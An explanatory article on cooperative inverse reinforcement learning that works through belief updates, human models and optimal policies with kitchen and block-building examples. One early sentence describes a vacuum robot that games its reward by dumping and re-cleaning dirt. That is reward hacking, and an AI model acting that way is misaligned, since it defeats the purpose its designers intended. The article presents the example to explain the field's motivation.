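# Optimal policies for an agent that infers a human's preferences in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

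## The setting: two actors, one world and a hidden reward function

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working on the same task when only the person knows what counts as success. The machine receives the same reward as the person, but it has to infer what she wants from her behaviour, and it has to act in the meantime. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the model, which many later papers call an assistance game. The two players have several names in this literature; here they are "the human" and "the agent".

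The model addresses the difficulty people have in writing down objectives. In a standard textbook example, designers reward a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. In a CIRL game, the agent starts with a range of candidate objectives and narrows it by watching the human, rather than being given a single objective at the start. The mathematical questions are which action is best given what the agent has seen so far, and whether that action can keep both players in a situation the human wants to leave.

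### One cook, then two

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a small kitchen example that illustrates all the basic concepts. A sandwich takes two units of bread and one of meat. Tomato soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes.

A cook is preparing a meal alone. The *state* is what she has prepared so far, written as (bread, meat, tomatoes), so an empty counter is (0, 0, 0). Her *actions* are to prepare one unit of an ingredient or to do nothing. *Transition probabilities* give the chance that an action leads to each possible next state. If the toaster burns one slice in ten, preparing bread leads from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0) with probability 0.9 and leaves the counter empty with probability 0.1. The *reward* is a number for each step, here 1 when she completes the meal she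 wants and 0 otherwise. Together these make a Markov decision process (MDP), where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every situation.

A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 puts rewards at different times on a common scale. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, and the sum of the discounted rewards is the *return*. If γ = 0.9 and the toaster works, the lone cook completes her sandwich on her third action, two steps after the first, so her return is 0.9² = 0.81.

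Now a second actor joins her, and both choose an action at the same moment. The next state depends on both choices, called the joint action, so the transition probability becomes T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the chance of reaching state s′ from state s when the human does a_H and the agent does a_R (R for "robot"). Suppose the counter stands at (1, 0, 0) and the human adds meat. If the agent adds bread in the same step, they have a sandwich. If it adds a tomato, they have (1, 1, 1) and can't make a sandwich unless someone can take the tomato out again. Whether the human's action gets them out of a state can also depend on what the agent does in that step.

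### The game in full

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game as a tuple M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩.

| Element | Meaning | In the kitchen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S | the set of world states | the units prepared so far |
| A_H, A_R | the actions open to the human and to the agent | one unit of an ingredient, or nothing |
| T | the distribution of the next state, given the state and the joint action | how the counts change |
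| Θ | the possible reward parameters θ; only the human observes the actual one, and it stays fixed | sandwich or soup |
| R | the shared reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) | 1 for completing the meal θ, otherwise 0 |
| P₀ | the joint distribution of the starting state and θ | an empty counter, even odds on the meal |
| γ | the discount factor, from 0 to 1 | 0.9 |

The game begins with the starting state and θ drawn from P₀. Only the human sees θ, though both players know P₀. At each step, both players observe the current state and choose their actions. Both then receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) and see each other's action. The next state is then drawn from T.

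The reward counts towards the agent's score, but the agent cannot observe it because its policy takes only past states and past actions as input. If the agent could see its score, it could often infer θ directly. In the game as defined, the human's behaviour is the only evidence about θ that arrives after the start.

Later work varies the set-up. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses the same tuple, but the human moves first in each step and the agent sees her move before choosing its own. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which θ can change from round to round. In this game, the agent does see the reward after each round, but not what its other actions would have earned.

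All these versions assume that the human fully knows θ. *Learning known information when the information is not*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that this assumption is false and sometimes harmful. It describes a person as having a collection of partial models, each with clear preferences in familiar situations, from which a single "true" reward function would have to be synthesized. If so, θ must partly be constructed, and observing the human more closely will not be enough to determine it.

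### How it differs from inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from someone's behaviour and looks for the reward function it optimises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two faults with an obvious plan for a helpful machine, which is to watch a person, infer her reward function and then act on it.

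First, the agent should not adopt the human's wants as its own. IRL can infer from a person's morning behaviour that she wants coffee, but the robot should get coffee for her rather than want it for itself. The agent's objective is therefore always to maximize the human's reward, and it learns how to do so.

The second, deeper fault is that IRL assumes the person acts efficiently, as if unobserved, while the machine only watches. Making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make coffee. A person with a willing helper would explain the steps and point out where the spare beans are, and the helper would ask what the steam button does, or try it and make a mistake. In a CIRL game both players can act from the first step, so a good policy can include all of this. Neither player needs a separate incentive to teach or learn, because both gain when the agent understands θ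 sooner.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example involving office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human acts once and can make two items in any mix. Then the agent acts once and can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49. If the human acts as if she were alone, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her. An agent that expects her to act this way learns only that θ is below 0.5, so it estimates θ as 0.25, the average of the remaining values, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she had made one of each, she would have given up 0.02 on her own move, but the agent would have made 50 of each, worth 50.

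Making two staples yields a total reward of 92(1 − θ) and making one of each yields 51, so she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. An expert acting alone, as IRL assumes, would do so only when θ is exactly one half. In some games, then, the best response to an agent that expects expert behaviour is to depart from that behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw the same effect in simulated navigation with 500 randomly drawn reward parameters, where demonstrations designed to be instructive led the agent to better policies than expert demonstrations did.

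### Hidden goals, beliefs and POMDPs

CIRL had a close predecessor. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) describe a person who picks a goal from a finite set, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and an assistant that sees the state of the world and her actions but not the goal. The two take turns. (The paper calls the person the "agent".) They call the model a hidden-goal MDP. Unlike the CIRL tuple, its tuple includes the human's policy, which gives the probability of each of her actions in each state for each goal. This policy need not be good, but it is fixed in advance, so mathematically she is part of the environment. That makes the assistant's problem simpler, but it also means she cannot decide to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make her a decision-maker for this reason.

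Such an assistant has to plan with incomplete information, and the standard tool for that is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP has a single actor, which cannot see part of the state. After each action, the actor gets an observation that bears on the hidden part and uses it to update its *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possibility. In the kitchen, the hidden part is the meal, and the observation is the ingredient the human has just prepared. The agent's plan specifies what to do after each possible observation. In one example from Malik and colleagues, the agent prepares meat now, and next prepares bread if the human prepared bread, a tomato if she prepared a tomato, and nothing if she prepared meat.

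This works as long as her choices depend only on the state and the meal she wants. Once she picks an ingredient based on how the agent will interpret it, her behaviour changes with the agent's plan, and the agent no longer has a fixed environment to plan in. Malik and colleagues use this difference to distinguish a POMDP from a CIRL game. Even so, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved, by converting the game into a larger POMDP, that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the agent's belief.

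### Three meanings of "optimal"

Papers on assistance games use "optimal policy" with three different meanings. We can distinguish them in the kitchen example if both players move at once, nobody can take an ingredient back out, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Two cooks need at least two steps to make either meal, so no policy can earn more than 0.9.

The *optimal policy pair* is the human policy and agent policy that together have the highest expected return. In one such pair, the human opens with bread if she wants a sandwich and with a tomato if she wants soup, while the agent opens with meat. After one step the agent knows the meal, and they finish it in the next, for a return of 0.9 either way. Bread would be just as useful an opening for the soup, but she chooses the tomato to tell the agent which meal she wants. This pair assumes that the players agreed on their roles before the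 human learned θ. Without an agreement, both may reach for the last slice of bread and end up with three. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore warn that computing the optimal pair is not the same as solving the game, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treat coordination as a separate problem from computation.

A *best response* takes one player's policy as given. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines the agent's best response as the policy with the highest expected return against a fixed human policy. Suppose the human always opens with bread and then adds whatever her recipe still needs. The agent opens with meat. The counter now stands at (1, 1, 0), and the agent has learned nothing about her recipe. If the agent adds a tomato, that would finish a soup in this step but spoil a sandwich. If it adds nothing, the human can finish a sandwich in this step or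 a soup one step later. If the two recipes are equally likely, the expected return, discounted to the start of the game, is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for adding the tomato and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.855 for adding nothing, so the best response is to add nothing.

The *oracle policy* is the best policy for an agent that knows θ. An agent following it with the same bread-first human would add the tomato if the human wanted soup, hold back if the human wanted a sandwich, and earn 0.9 in both cases. When the human wants soup, the best response therefore earns 0.09 less than the oracle policy. The agent has no better policy available, because it has not yet seen evidence of which meal the human wants.

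The loss can be much larger. If the agent begins 95 per cent sure of soup, then at (1, 1, 0), counting from that step, adding the tomato is worth 0.95 and holding back is worth 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.905, so the best response is to add the tomato. A human who wanted a sandwich then gets nothing, and no later action of hers can change that, even though the agent calculated correctly.

If the human moves first in each step, as in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's version, the agent sees her second ingredient before it acts, so the best response does as well as the oracle. A gap still remains in their own block-building example because one human move can be equally good for two different goals.

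The usual measure of the gap is *regret*, the true reward that a policy loses compared with one that knew the truth from the start. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) use it in this sense in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, and Fern and colleagues also compare their assistant with an oracle that knows the goal. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead define regret against the best policy pair in hindsight, in which the agent still sees only the human's action, so an agent with no regret in their sense can have a good deal in the usual sense. From here on, regret has the usual sense. One of Everitt and colleagues' examples is a CIRL agent that systematically misreads the human's action in a certain state as a wish to stay there, and so rates that state far above its true worth.

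## Inferring the reward from the human's actions

After each of the human's actions, the agent revises its belief b(θ) with Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π_H(a_H | s, θ)

The last factor, the human model, is the probability, under the agent's assumptions, that a human with reward parameter θ does a_H in state s. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The agent calculates the product for every θ, then divides each one by the sum of all the products so that the new beliefs add up to 1.

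### One update in numbers

In the kitchen example, the counter is empty, the human is equally likely to want a sandwich or soup, and the agent only watches for now. The agent models the human as an expert who cooks alone and picks at random among her best actions. If she wants a sandwich, bread and meat are equally good first ingredients, and a tomato would spoil it. If she wants soup, all three ingredients are equally good. She prepares bread.

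| Meal | Belief before | Probability of bread | Product | Belief after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandwich | 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.6 |
| Soup | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.167 | 0.4 |

If she adds meat next, the belief stays at 0.6. From (1, 0, 0), the best actions are bread or meat for a sandwich, and meat or a tomato for soup, so she adds meat with probability 1/2 in either case. Adding a second slice of bread would show that she wants a sandwich, because the soup takes only one slice.

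The same calculation is often quicker in odds. An action multiplies the odds between two goals by the ratio of its probabilities under those goals, so bread turns odds of 1:1 into 3:2. The agent learns nothing from an action that is equally likely under both goals.

The transition probabilities do not appear in the update because they are the same for every reward function and cancel, as Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For example, the agent learns nothing about the meal if the toaster burns the slice. The agent's own actions are not evidence about θ either, since it chooses them without knowing θ. The update assumes that the agent saw the human's action correctly, which is false in Everitt and colleagues' example of the misread action.

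Everything else depends on the human model. With other models, the same slice of bread can leave the agent's belief that the human wants a sandwich at 0.58 or raise it to 1.

### An expert who acts as if alone

The model in the table is the usual assumption of IRL, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call demonstration by expert. An agent with this model can discard every θ for which the human's action would have been a mistake. Among the rest, it shifts probability towards those under which she had fewer equally good alternatives, which is why bread was evidence for the sandwich.

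This lets the agent eliminate possibilities quickly, but it may not recover if the human makes a mistake. Once she picks up a tomato, the agent is certain she wants soup and gives the sandwich a probability of zero. Each update multiplies the previous probability, so the sandwich stays at zero whatever she does next, even if she wanted one and picked up the tomato by accident.

Many different reward functions can also lead to the same expert behaviour, and Bajgar and colleagues note that some of this ambiguity remains even with unlimited demonstrations. Several early IRL algorithms computed the set of reward functions that fit the behaviour and then used a rule of thumb to select one. A Bayesian agent keeps the whole set and assigns probabilities to the reward functions in it, which represent its remaining uncertainty.

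### A human who makes mistakes

The usual repair is to assume that the human is Boltzmann-rational:

π_H(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ))

Q(s, a; θ) is the expected return if the human takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on, and β controls how reliably she picks the better action. She chooses at random when β = 0, and her behavior approaches that of the expert in the previous model as β goes to infinity.

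When the lone cook wants a sandwich, Q at the empty counter is 0.81 for bread or meat, 0.729 for doing nothing (she finishes one step later) and 0 for a tomato. When she wants soup, Q is 0.729 for each ingredient and 0.656 for doing nothing. With β = 5, she opens with bread 37 per cent of the time for a sandwich and 27 per cent of the time for soup, so seeing bread first raises the belief in a sandwich from 0.5 to 0.58. She opens with a tomato 0.6 per cent of the time for a sandwich and 27 per cent of the time for soup, so seeing a tomato first raises the belief in soup from 0.5 to 0.98, though later actions can still reverse this belief.

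Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, proved that an agent can learn more from a person who makes mistakes than from one who acts optimally. For example, if a cup of coffee is worth either 1 or 3 to the human and going without is worth 0, an expert takes the coffee in both cases, and the agent learns nothing about its value from her choice. A Boltzmann-rational human with β = 1 takes it 73 per cent of the time if it is worth 1 and 95 per cent of the time if it is worth 3, so a single refusal multiplies the odds on the lower value by 5.7. Chan and colleagues constructed a family of such one-state problems, with any number of reward parameters, in which the Boltzmann policy determines θ completely and the expert's policy gives no information about it. Their result concerns the whole policy, and an agent would need many observations to estimate the exact probabilities of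 the human's choices. In the coffee example, one acceptance multiplies the odds on the higher value by only 1.3.

They found something similar for short-sightedness in a driving simulation with four candidate reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the agent learned almost nothing. The agent gained about half of the available information from a driver who planned three steps ahead. But this agent had a correct model of the driver's short-sightedness. In other simulations, treating a biased human as Boltzmann-rational left the agent worse off than keeping its prior would have.

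An agent that uses the Boltzmann formula assumes that the human's choices satisfy a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this condition, how much more likely she is to choose one action than another depends only on the difference in their values, not on which other actions are available. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) shows that the condition implies the exponential form when there are at least three actions and better actions are always more likely than worse ones. Pitis proposes the condition as a design rule for artificial agents, so the derivation is not evidence that people choose this way.

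The condition fails when actions are near-duplicates. If a language model chooses among eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of each other, the formula gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91 per cent. Similarly, an agent that counts ten identical tomatoes as ten actions will overestimate how often a cook reaches for a tomato. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this in their block-building example by treating placements that differ only by a turn or a shift as one action.

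The agent can also learn only the product of β and the scale of the rewards from the human's choices, because halving β and doubling every reward leaves all the probabilities the same. An agent that sees someone choose inconsistently between two dishes therefore cannot tell whether she hardly cares which she gets or is choosing carelessly, unless it has other information about β or the scale of the rewards.

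Boltzmann rationality describes people poorly when they work on a long task. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behaviour with recordings of five people building houses in Minecraft. They scored each model by cross entropy, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to what the people did. A neural network trained to approximate Boltzmann rationality scored 12.2, against 1.9 for the best model trained to imitate the recordings. It also built too quickly, finishing 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, while people finished 42 per cent. A hybrid that planned ahead but started from imitated behaviour scored 2.0 and built at nearly the human pace. Some of the gap may come from how the network was trained rather than from the formula, but an agent that relied on this model would greatly overestimate how quickly people build.

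The Boltzmann model also takes a lot of computation, because the agent must solve a planning problem to find Q for each candidate θ. Bajgar and colleagues instead keep a probability distribution over Q itself and recover the reward in one step from R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max_a′ Q(s′, a′)]. This made theirs the first Bayesian IRL method to train from raw pixels, on two Atari games, though it still learns from an expert who is not trying to teach.

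### A human who teaches

A human who knows that the agent is watching may choose her actions partly to inform it. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) gives a simple model of this. The teacher imagines an observer who assumes she is just doing the task. She picks each demonstration with a probability proportional to the observer's resulting belief in the true reward function raised to a power α, which sets how strongly she favours the clearest demonstration.

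In the kitchen example, the imagined observer uses the expert model. Bread or meat would put its belief in soup at 0.4, and a tomato would put it at 1. With α = 1, a teacher who wants soup therefore starts with a tomato 56 per cent of the time and with bread 22 per cent of the time. A teacher who wants a sandwich chooses bread or meat with equal probability. If the agent knows this and sees bread, its belief in a sandwich rises to 0.69, compared with 0.6 under the expert model, because a teacher who wanted soup would probably have chosen a tomato. As α grows, the probability that a teacher who wants soup starts with a tomato approaches 1, and so does the agent's belief in a sandwich after it sees bread.

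Ho and colleagues tested whether people behave like this. In one experiment, participants moved through a grid with three possible goal squares. Some only had to reach the goal, while others had to show a partner where it was. Reaching the goal revealed its location either way, but participants who were showing a partner chose the path that indicated it early in 1.8 of 3 trials on average, against 1.1 for the rest. In another experiment, coloured tiles were either safe or carried a two-point penalty. Participants who were showing a partner walked over several safe colours and doubled back between them, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 for those who were just doing the task. A standard IRL algorithm that did not model teaching recovered the reward function better from the teachers' paths than from the others'. The teachers scored about as many points as the others because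 extra steps on safe tiles lost no points.

### The 2016 gridworld experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had simulated the same combination of a human who teaches and an agent that interprets her actions as an expert's. In the first half of their game, the human steers a robot across a grid while the agent watches. The agent then starts from a random square and steers alone. The reward of a square is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, with weights θ, and each feature is strongest near its own centre on the grid. The agent estimates θ with maximum-entropy IRL, which applies the Boltzmann model to whole paths.

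The simulated expert went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there. The simulated teacher chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ)ᵀθ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) adds up the features along the path and φ_θ is the total that the agent would expect on average from a human with weights θ. The first term is her reward on the path. The second is a penalty for paths that would give the agent a wrong idea of the weights, and η sets the balance. On a map with two good areas, the teacher visited both, and the agent inferred a much more accurate reward function than it did from the expert, who had shown it only one.

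Over the 500 sets of weights, teaching lowered regret and brought the inferred reward function closer to the true one on two further measures. Teaching's advantage on those two measures was larger with 3 features than with 10. The researchers took this as a sign that 3 weights are easier to teach.

A follow-up experiment varied λ, a parameter of maximum-entropy IRL that corresponds to β and sets how close to optimal the agent expects the human to be. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value. When λ is near 0, the agent expects random paths whatever the weights are, so it learns nothing. When λ is very large, the agent expects only the best path, and many different weights share the same best path, so the teacher can't show the agent which of them is correct. This agrees with Chan and colleagues' later result, though here only the agent's assumption changed. Both players in these experiments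 were programs, and the teacher knew exactly how the agent learned.

### An agent that expects teaching

In the models so far, the human teaches but the agent does not know it. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) models an agent that takes the teaching into account. The human is *pedagogic*, meaning that she considers how her actions will change the agent's belief, and the agent is *pragmatic*, meaning that it interprets her actions with that in mind. Unlike the teacher in Ho and colleagues' model, she has no separate goal of informing the agent. She is Boltzmann-rational with respect to the reward the two of them will achieve together, and informing the agent often increases that reward.

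This makes the update circular. The agent's new belief depends on the human's policy, her policy depends on the value of each action, and that value depends on how the agent will act on its new belief. Fisac and colleagues solve for a fixed point, a mutually consistent set of values and beliefs, by working backwards one step at a time from the end of the task.

In the cooking simulation, a human wants soup while the agent believes she wants salad. She waits in her second turn. An agent that interprets her actions literally keeps its belief, and the meal fails. A pragmatic agent reasons that she would have added spinach then if she wanted salad, and switches to soup. With four recipes and β = 5, the pedagogic human and pragmatic agent cooked the right meal 97 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent for an expert human with an agent that expected an expert. With β = 1 the figures were 29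 and 24 per cent, because a very erratic human cannot signal much. In every case the simulated human behaved as the agent's model predicted.

There can be more than one fixed point. A human with a red and a blue button might press the red button for the red object or, if both players expect it, for the blue object. Both conventions are consistent, but an agent that has settled on a different one from the human will misread her every time.

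### How little one expert action can reveal

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use a block-building task to show how much this choice of human model matters. A human and an agent are building one of two four-block shapes, wide or tall, and two blocks are already stacked. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The human places a block, then the agent sees it and places the last one. Each correct block adds 1 to the reward and each wrong block subtracts 1.

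| Human's block, agent's block | Reward if she wants wide | Reward if she wants tall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| side, side | 2 | 0 |
| side, top | 0 | 2 |
| top, side | 0 | 2 |
| top, top | −2 | 0 |

Suppose she wants the wide shape, the agent's belief in it is b, and the agent expects a near-perfect expert who acts as if alone. Such an expert always places her block at the side if she wants the wide shape. If she wants the tall one, either position is fine and she chooses each half of the time. She places a block at the side, and the agent's belief in the wide shape becomes

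b · 1 / (b · 1 + (1 − b) · ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

The agent cannot learn more than this, even if it assumes a more reliable expert, because the probabilities 1 and ½ are already those of a perfect expert. More generally, if k actions are optimal for the true goal, m are optimal for the other, and the observed action is optimal for both, the agent's belief in the true goal can rise from b to at most mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). Here k = 1 and m = 2.

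Let b = 0.2. The belief rises only to 0.4/1.2, or one third. The agent now expects 2 × ⅓ = 0.67 from placing its block at the side and 2 × ⅔ = 1.33 from placing it on top, so it places it on top and completes the tall shape. The human could not have done better by starting on top, because under the expert model that would rule out the wide shape. The agent would then place its block at the side, which again completes the tall shape. She gets the wrong structure whatever she does, even though every step of the agent's calculation is correct given its model. The same happens for any b below one third, the point at which 2b/(1 + b) reaches one half.

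The limit applies to one action. Each block she places at the side doubles the odds on the wide shape, here from 1:4 to 1:2, and two more would have raised them to 2:1. But the structure is finished after the agent's move, so she can't place any more.

### Four levels of reasoning

To get past the limit, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replace the search for a fixed point with a short chain of imagined players. Each player is labeled H for the human or R for the agent, and reasons about the one before it.

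| Player | How it chooses |
| --- | --- |
| H0 | acts as if alone, with Boltzmann parameter β_H |
| R1 | updates its belief as if the human were H0, then picks better responses more often, with parameter β_R |
| H2 | predicts R1's response to each of her actions and chooses by the joint result, with parameter β_H |
| R3 | updates its belief as if the human were H2, then picks the best response |

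Only R3 acts in the real world, and the other three are calculations inside R3. R1 and R3 compare responses, and H2 compares results, on the assumption that both players will know the goal from the next step on.

Suppose b = 0.2, β_R = 1 and H0 is a near-perfect expert. If the human places her block at the side, R1 assigns probability one third to the wide shape and places its own block at the side with probability 0.34. If she places it on top, R1 is sure of the tall shape, but because it chooses noisily it still puts its block on top with probability 0.12. If H2 wants the wide shape, her expected reward is 2 × 0.34 = 0.68 for placing her block at the side and −2 × 0.12 = −0.24 for placing it on top. If she wants the tall shape, her expected reward is 2 × 0.66 = 1.32 for the side and 2 × 0.88 = 1.76 for the top.

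When she wanted the tall shape, H0 was indifferent between the two positions. H2 prefers to put the block on top, because that leaves R1 less uncertain and so less likely to respond wrongly. The best action is now to put the block at the side for the wide shape and on top for the tall shape. If H2 always chooses the best action, R3's belief in the wide shape rises from 0.2 to 1 when R3 sees a block at the side, and R3 completes the wide shape. The ordering is the same for any b strictly between 0 and 1.

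R3's inference depends on the noise in R1. If R1 always chose its best response, it would complete the tall shape after either action. H2 would then earn 0 from both positions when she wants the wide shape and 2 from both when she wants the tall one, so R3 could not infer her preference from her action.

### When one action settles the goal

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game *action-separable* at a given state and belief if it meets two conditions. First, H2 must have best actions for each goal that are not best for any other goal. Second, signalling the goal through these actions must lose no reward, so each action, followed by the agent's best response, must earn as much as the two could earn if the agent had known the goal from the start. The block-building game is action-separable because side followed by side earns 2 for the wide shape, top followed by side earns 2 for the tall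 one, and no pair of moves earns more. The paperclip example is not, because the human gives up some of her own reward to inform the agent.

In an action-separable game with perfectly rational players, H2 and R3 form an optimal policy pair for the whole game. The human's first action reveals the goal, so the two players earn as much as a fully informed team would, and no pair of policies can earn more than that. Neither player can therefore gain by changing policy alone, so there is no need to compute H4, R5 and so on.

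The procedure checks both conditions and, if they hold, returns a list of which actions signal which goal. Its running time is proportional to |Θ| × |A_H| × |A_R|, the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions. This takes far less computation than planning over beliefs. The running time has no term for the number of states, so the values for a fully informed team must already be available.

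The first condition, that no two goals share a signal, requires at least as many human actions as goals. The Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues use has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses and a little over 20,000 actions, so no single action could identify the goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to future work the case in which an action fits several goals and only narrows down the possibilities.

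Their guarantee also needs a human who is close to perfectly rational. With b = 0.2 and β_R = 1, if the human places a block at the side, R3's belief in the wide shape is 0.71 by their formulas when β_H is 5. When β_H is 1, it is only 0.31, and R3 builds the tall shape as R1 would. The belief passes one half when β_H is about 2.7. If the designer makes the imagined R1 more precise, with β_R = 10, the difference between H2's two options shrinks so much that β_H has to exceed 500 for the belief to pass one half. The evidence comes from calculations and simulations of this one two-goal task, with no human participants.

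It matters a good deal whether real people would act as H2 does. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, had objected that it is riskier to mistake an ordinary human for a teacher than the reverse. The block-building game supports this. If the human is in fact H0 and wants the wide shape one time in five, R1 builds the wrong shape 20 per cent of the time and R3 does so 40 per cent of the time. R3 does worse because it takes every block at the side as a request for the wide shape, and half of the humans who want the tall shape start there. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that a pragmatic agent gives the human more control over the outcome, however accurate its model of her is. With R3, a human who knows the convention can get either shape, whereas with R1 at b = 0.2 she can only get the tall one.

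## Choosing an action from the belief

Choosing an action from the updated belief is easiest when the agent will never see another human action, for example because the human has finished demonstrating a task and left. The agent then needs the policy with the highest average return over the reward functions it still considers possible.

### When there is nothing more to learn

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this policy is the one that is optimal for the average reward function. For a fixed policy, let w(s) be the expected number of visits to state s, with a visit t steps from now counting γᵗ. The expected return is the sum of w(s)R(s) over all states. The visits depend on the policy and the transition probabilities but not on the reward function, so averaging over the agent's belief gives

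E[Σ_s w(s) R(s)] = Σ_s w(s) E[R(s)]

The right-hand side is the return of the same policy under the mean reward function. The agent can therefore average the rewards first and then solve an ordinary MDP. In simulations on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, Ramachandran and Amir found that this method lost less reward than an earlier IRL algorithm that picks one reward function.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the result to the last phase of a CIRL game, after the demonstrations, when the agent acts alone. In their version, the best policy is the one that would be optimal if θ equaled its mean under the agent's belief. This version requires the reward to be linear in θ, as it is when θ is a list of feature weights, because otherwise the reward at the mean θ can differ from the mean reward.

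An agent that acts on the mean θ, instead of averaging the reward over its belief, can choose badly. Suppose a thermostat's user has an ideal temperature θ of 18 or 24 degrees with equal probability, and the reward is 1 if the room is within one degree of θ and 0 if not. Setting the room to the mean, 21 degrees, gives a reward of 0 in either case. Averaging the two reward functions correctly gives 18 and 24 an expected reward of 0.5 each. In the kitchen example, θ is the name of a meal, so it has no mean, but the agent can still average the rewards.

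The argument also holds only if the agent has stopped learning. If the agent will see more human actions and respond to them, the states it visits will depend on θ, because the human's actions do. Then w and R vary together, and the agent can't average them separately.

### Paperclips and staples from the agent's side

In the office-supplies example, the agent moves last, so the theorem applies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the agent can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the agent knows that the human makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. When the agent sees the human make two staples, its belief changes from uniform on [0, 1] to uniform on [0, 1/3), with a mean of 1/6.

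| Agent's option | Expected reward at mean θ = 1/6 |
| --- | --- |
| 90 staples | 90 × 5/6 = 75 |
| 50 of each | 50 × 1/6 + 50 × 5/6 = 50 |
| 90 paperclips | 90 × 1/6 = 15 |

The agent makes 90 staples, which is its best option whenever the mean of its belief is below 4/9. It should make 50 staples and 50 paperclips if the mean is between 4/9 and 5/9, and 90 paperclips if the mean is above 5/9.

The best action for the mean of θ may not be the best for any value the agent considers possible. If the agent gives θ = 0.1 a probability of 0.55 and θ = 0.9 a probability of 0.45, the mean is 0.46, so it makes 50 of each and earns 50. If it knew θ, it would make 90 of one kind and earn 81 either way. But acting as if the more likely value were true would earn 48.6 on average, because the agent would earn 9 if θ were 0.9.

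The human can work out these responses in advance, so she departs from what an expert would do and makes one of each when θ is between 41/92, or about 0.446, and 51/92. If the agent knew θ, it would switch to making 50 of each at 4/9, or about 0.444. Between 4/9 and 41/92, the human would prefer the agent to make 50 of each but doesn't signal this, because she would lose more reward by making one of each herself than she would gain from the agent's response.

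She can also teach too much. Averaged over all values of θ, the two players together earn 69.0 if she acts as an expert, 69.3 if she switches at 41/92 and 51/92, and only 68.1 if she switches at 1/3 and 2/3. With the last pair of thresholds, she makes one of each at θ = 0.4, which leads to a total of 51, while two staples would have led to 55.2.

The agent gains a lot from her demonstration under any of these policies. Without a demonstration, the mean is 1/2 and the agent's best option earns 50. After watching an expert, it earns 67.5 on average. The difference of 17.5 is the *value of information*, the expected gain from observing something before choosing.

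### When the agent is still learning

In most assistance games, the agent acts and learns at the same time. If the human model is fixed, the agent's problem is a POMDP whose hidden part is θ, and the agent can plan over pairs of a state s and a belief b. Let V(s, b) be the highest expected return from such a pair. It satisfies the Bellman equation

V(s, b) = max over a_R of Σ_θ b(θ) Σ_{a_H} π_H(a_H | s, θ) [ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) V(s′, b′) ]

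Here b′ is the belief after the agent sees a_H, calculated with Bayes' rule. For each of its own actions, the agent averages over the reward parameters and over what the human might do under each of them. The first term in the brackets is the immediate reward, and the second is the discounted value of being in the next state with belief b′.

The equation contains no bonus for learning, so information is valuable only because it may help the agent choose a better action later. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) points out that a POMDP doesn't distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since in general every action does both. For example, stopping to ask for directions delays a robot's arrival, and driving on may lead to a crash that reveals a dead end. When both players move at once,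 the agent's current action can't affect what the human does in the same step, but it helps determine the next state and therefore what she can show the agent there.

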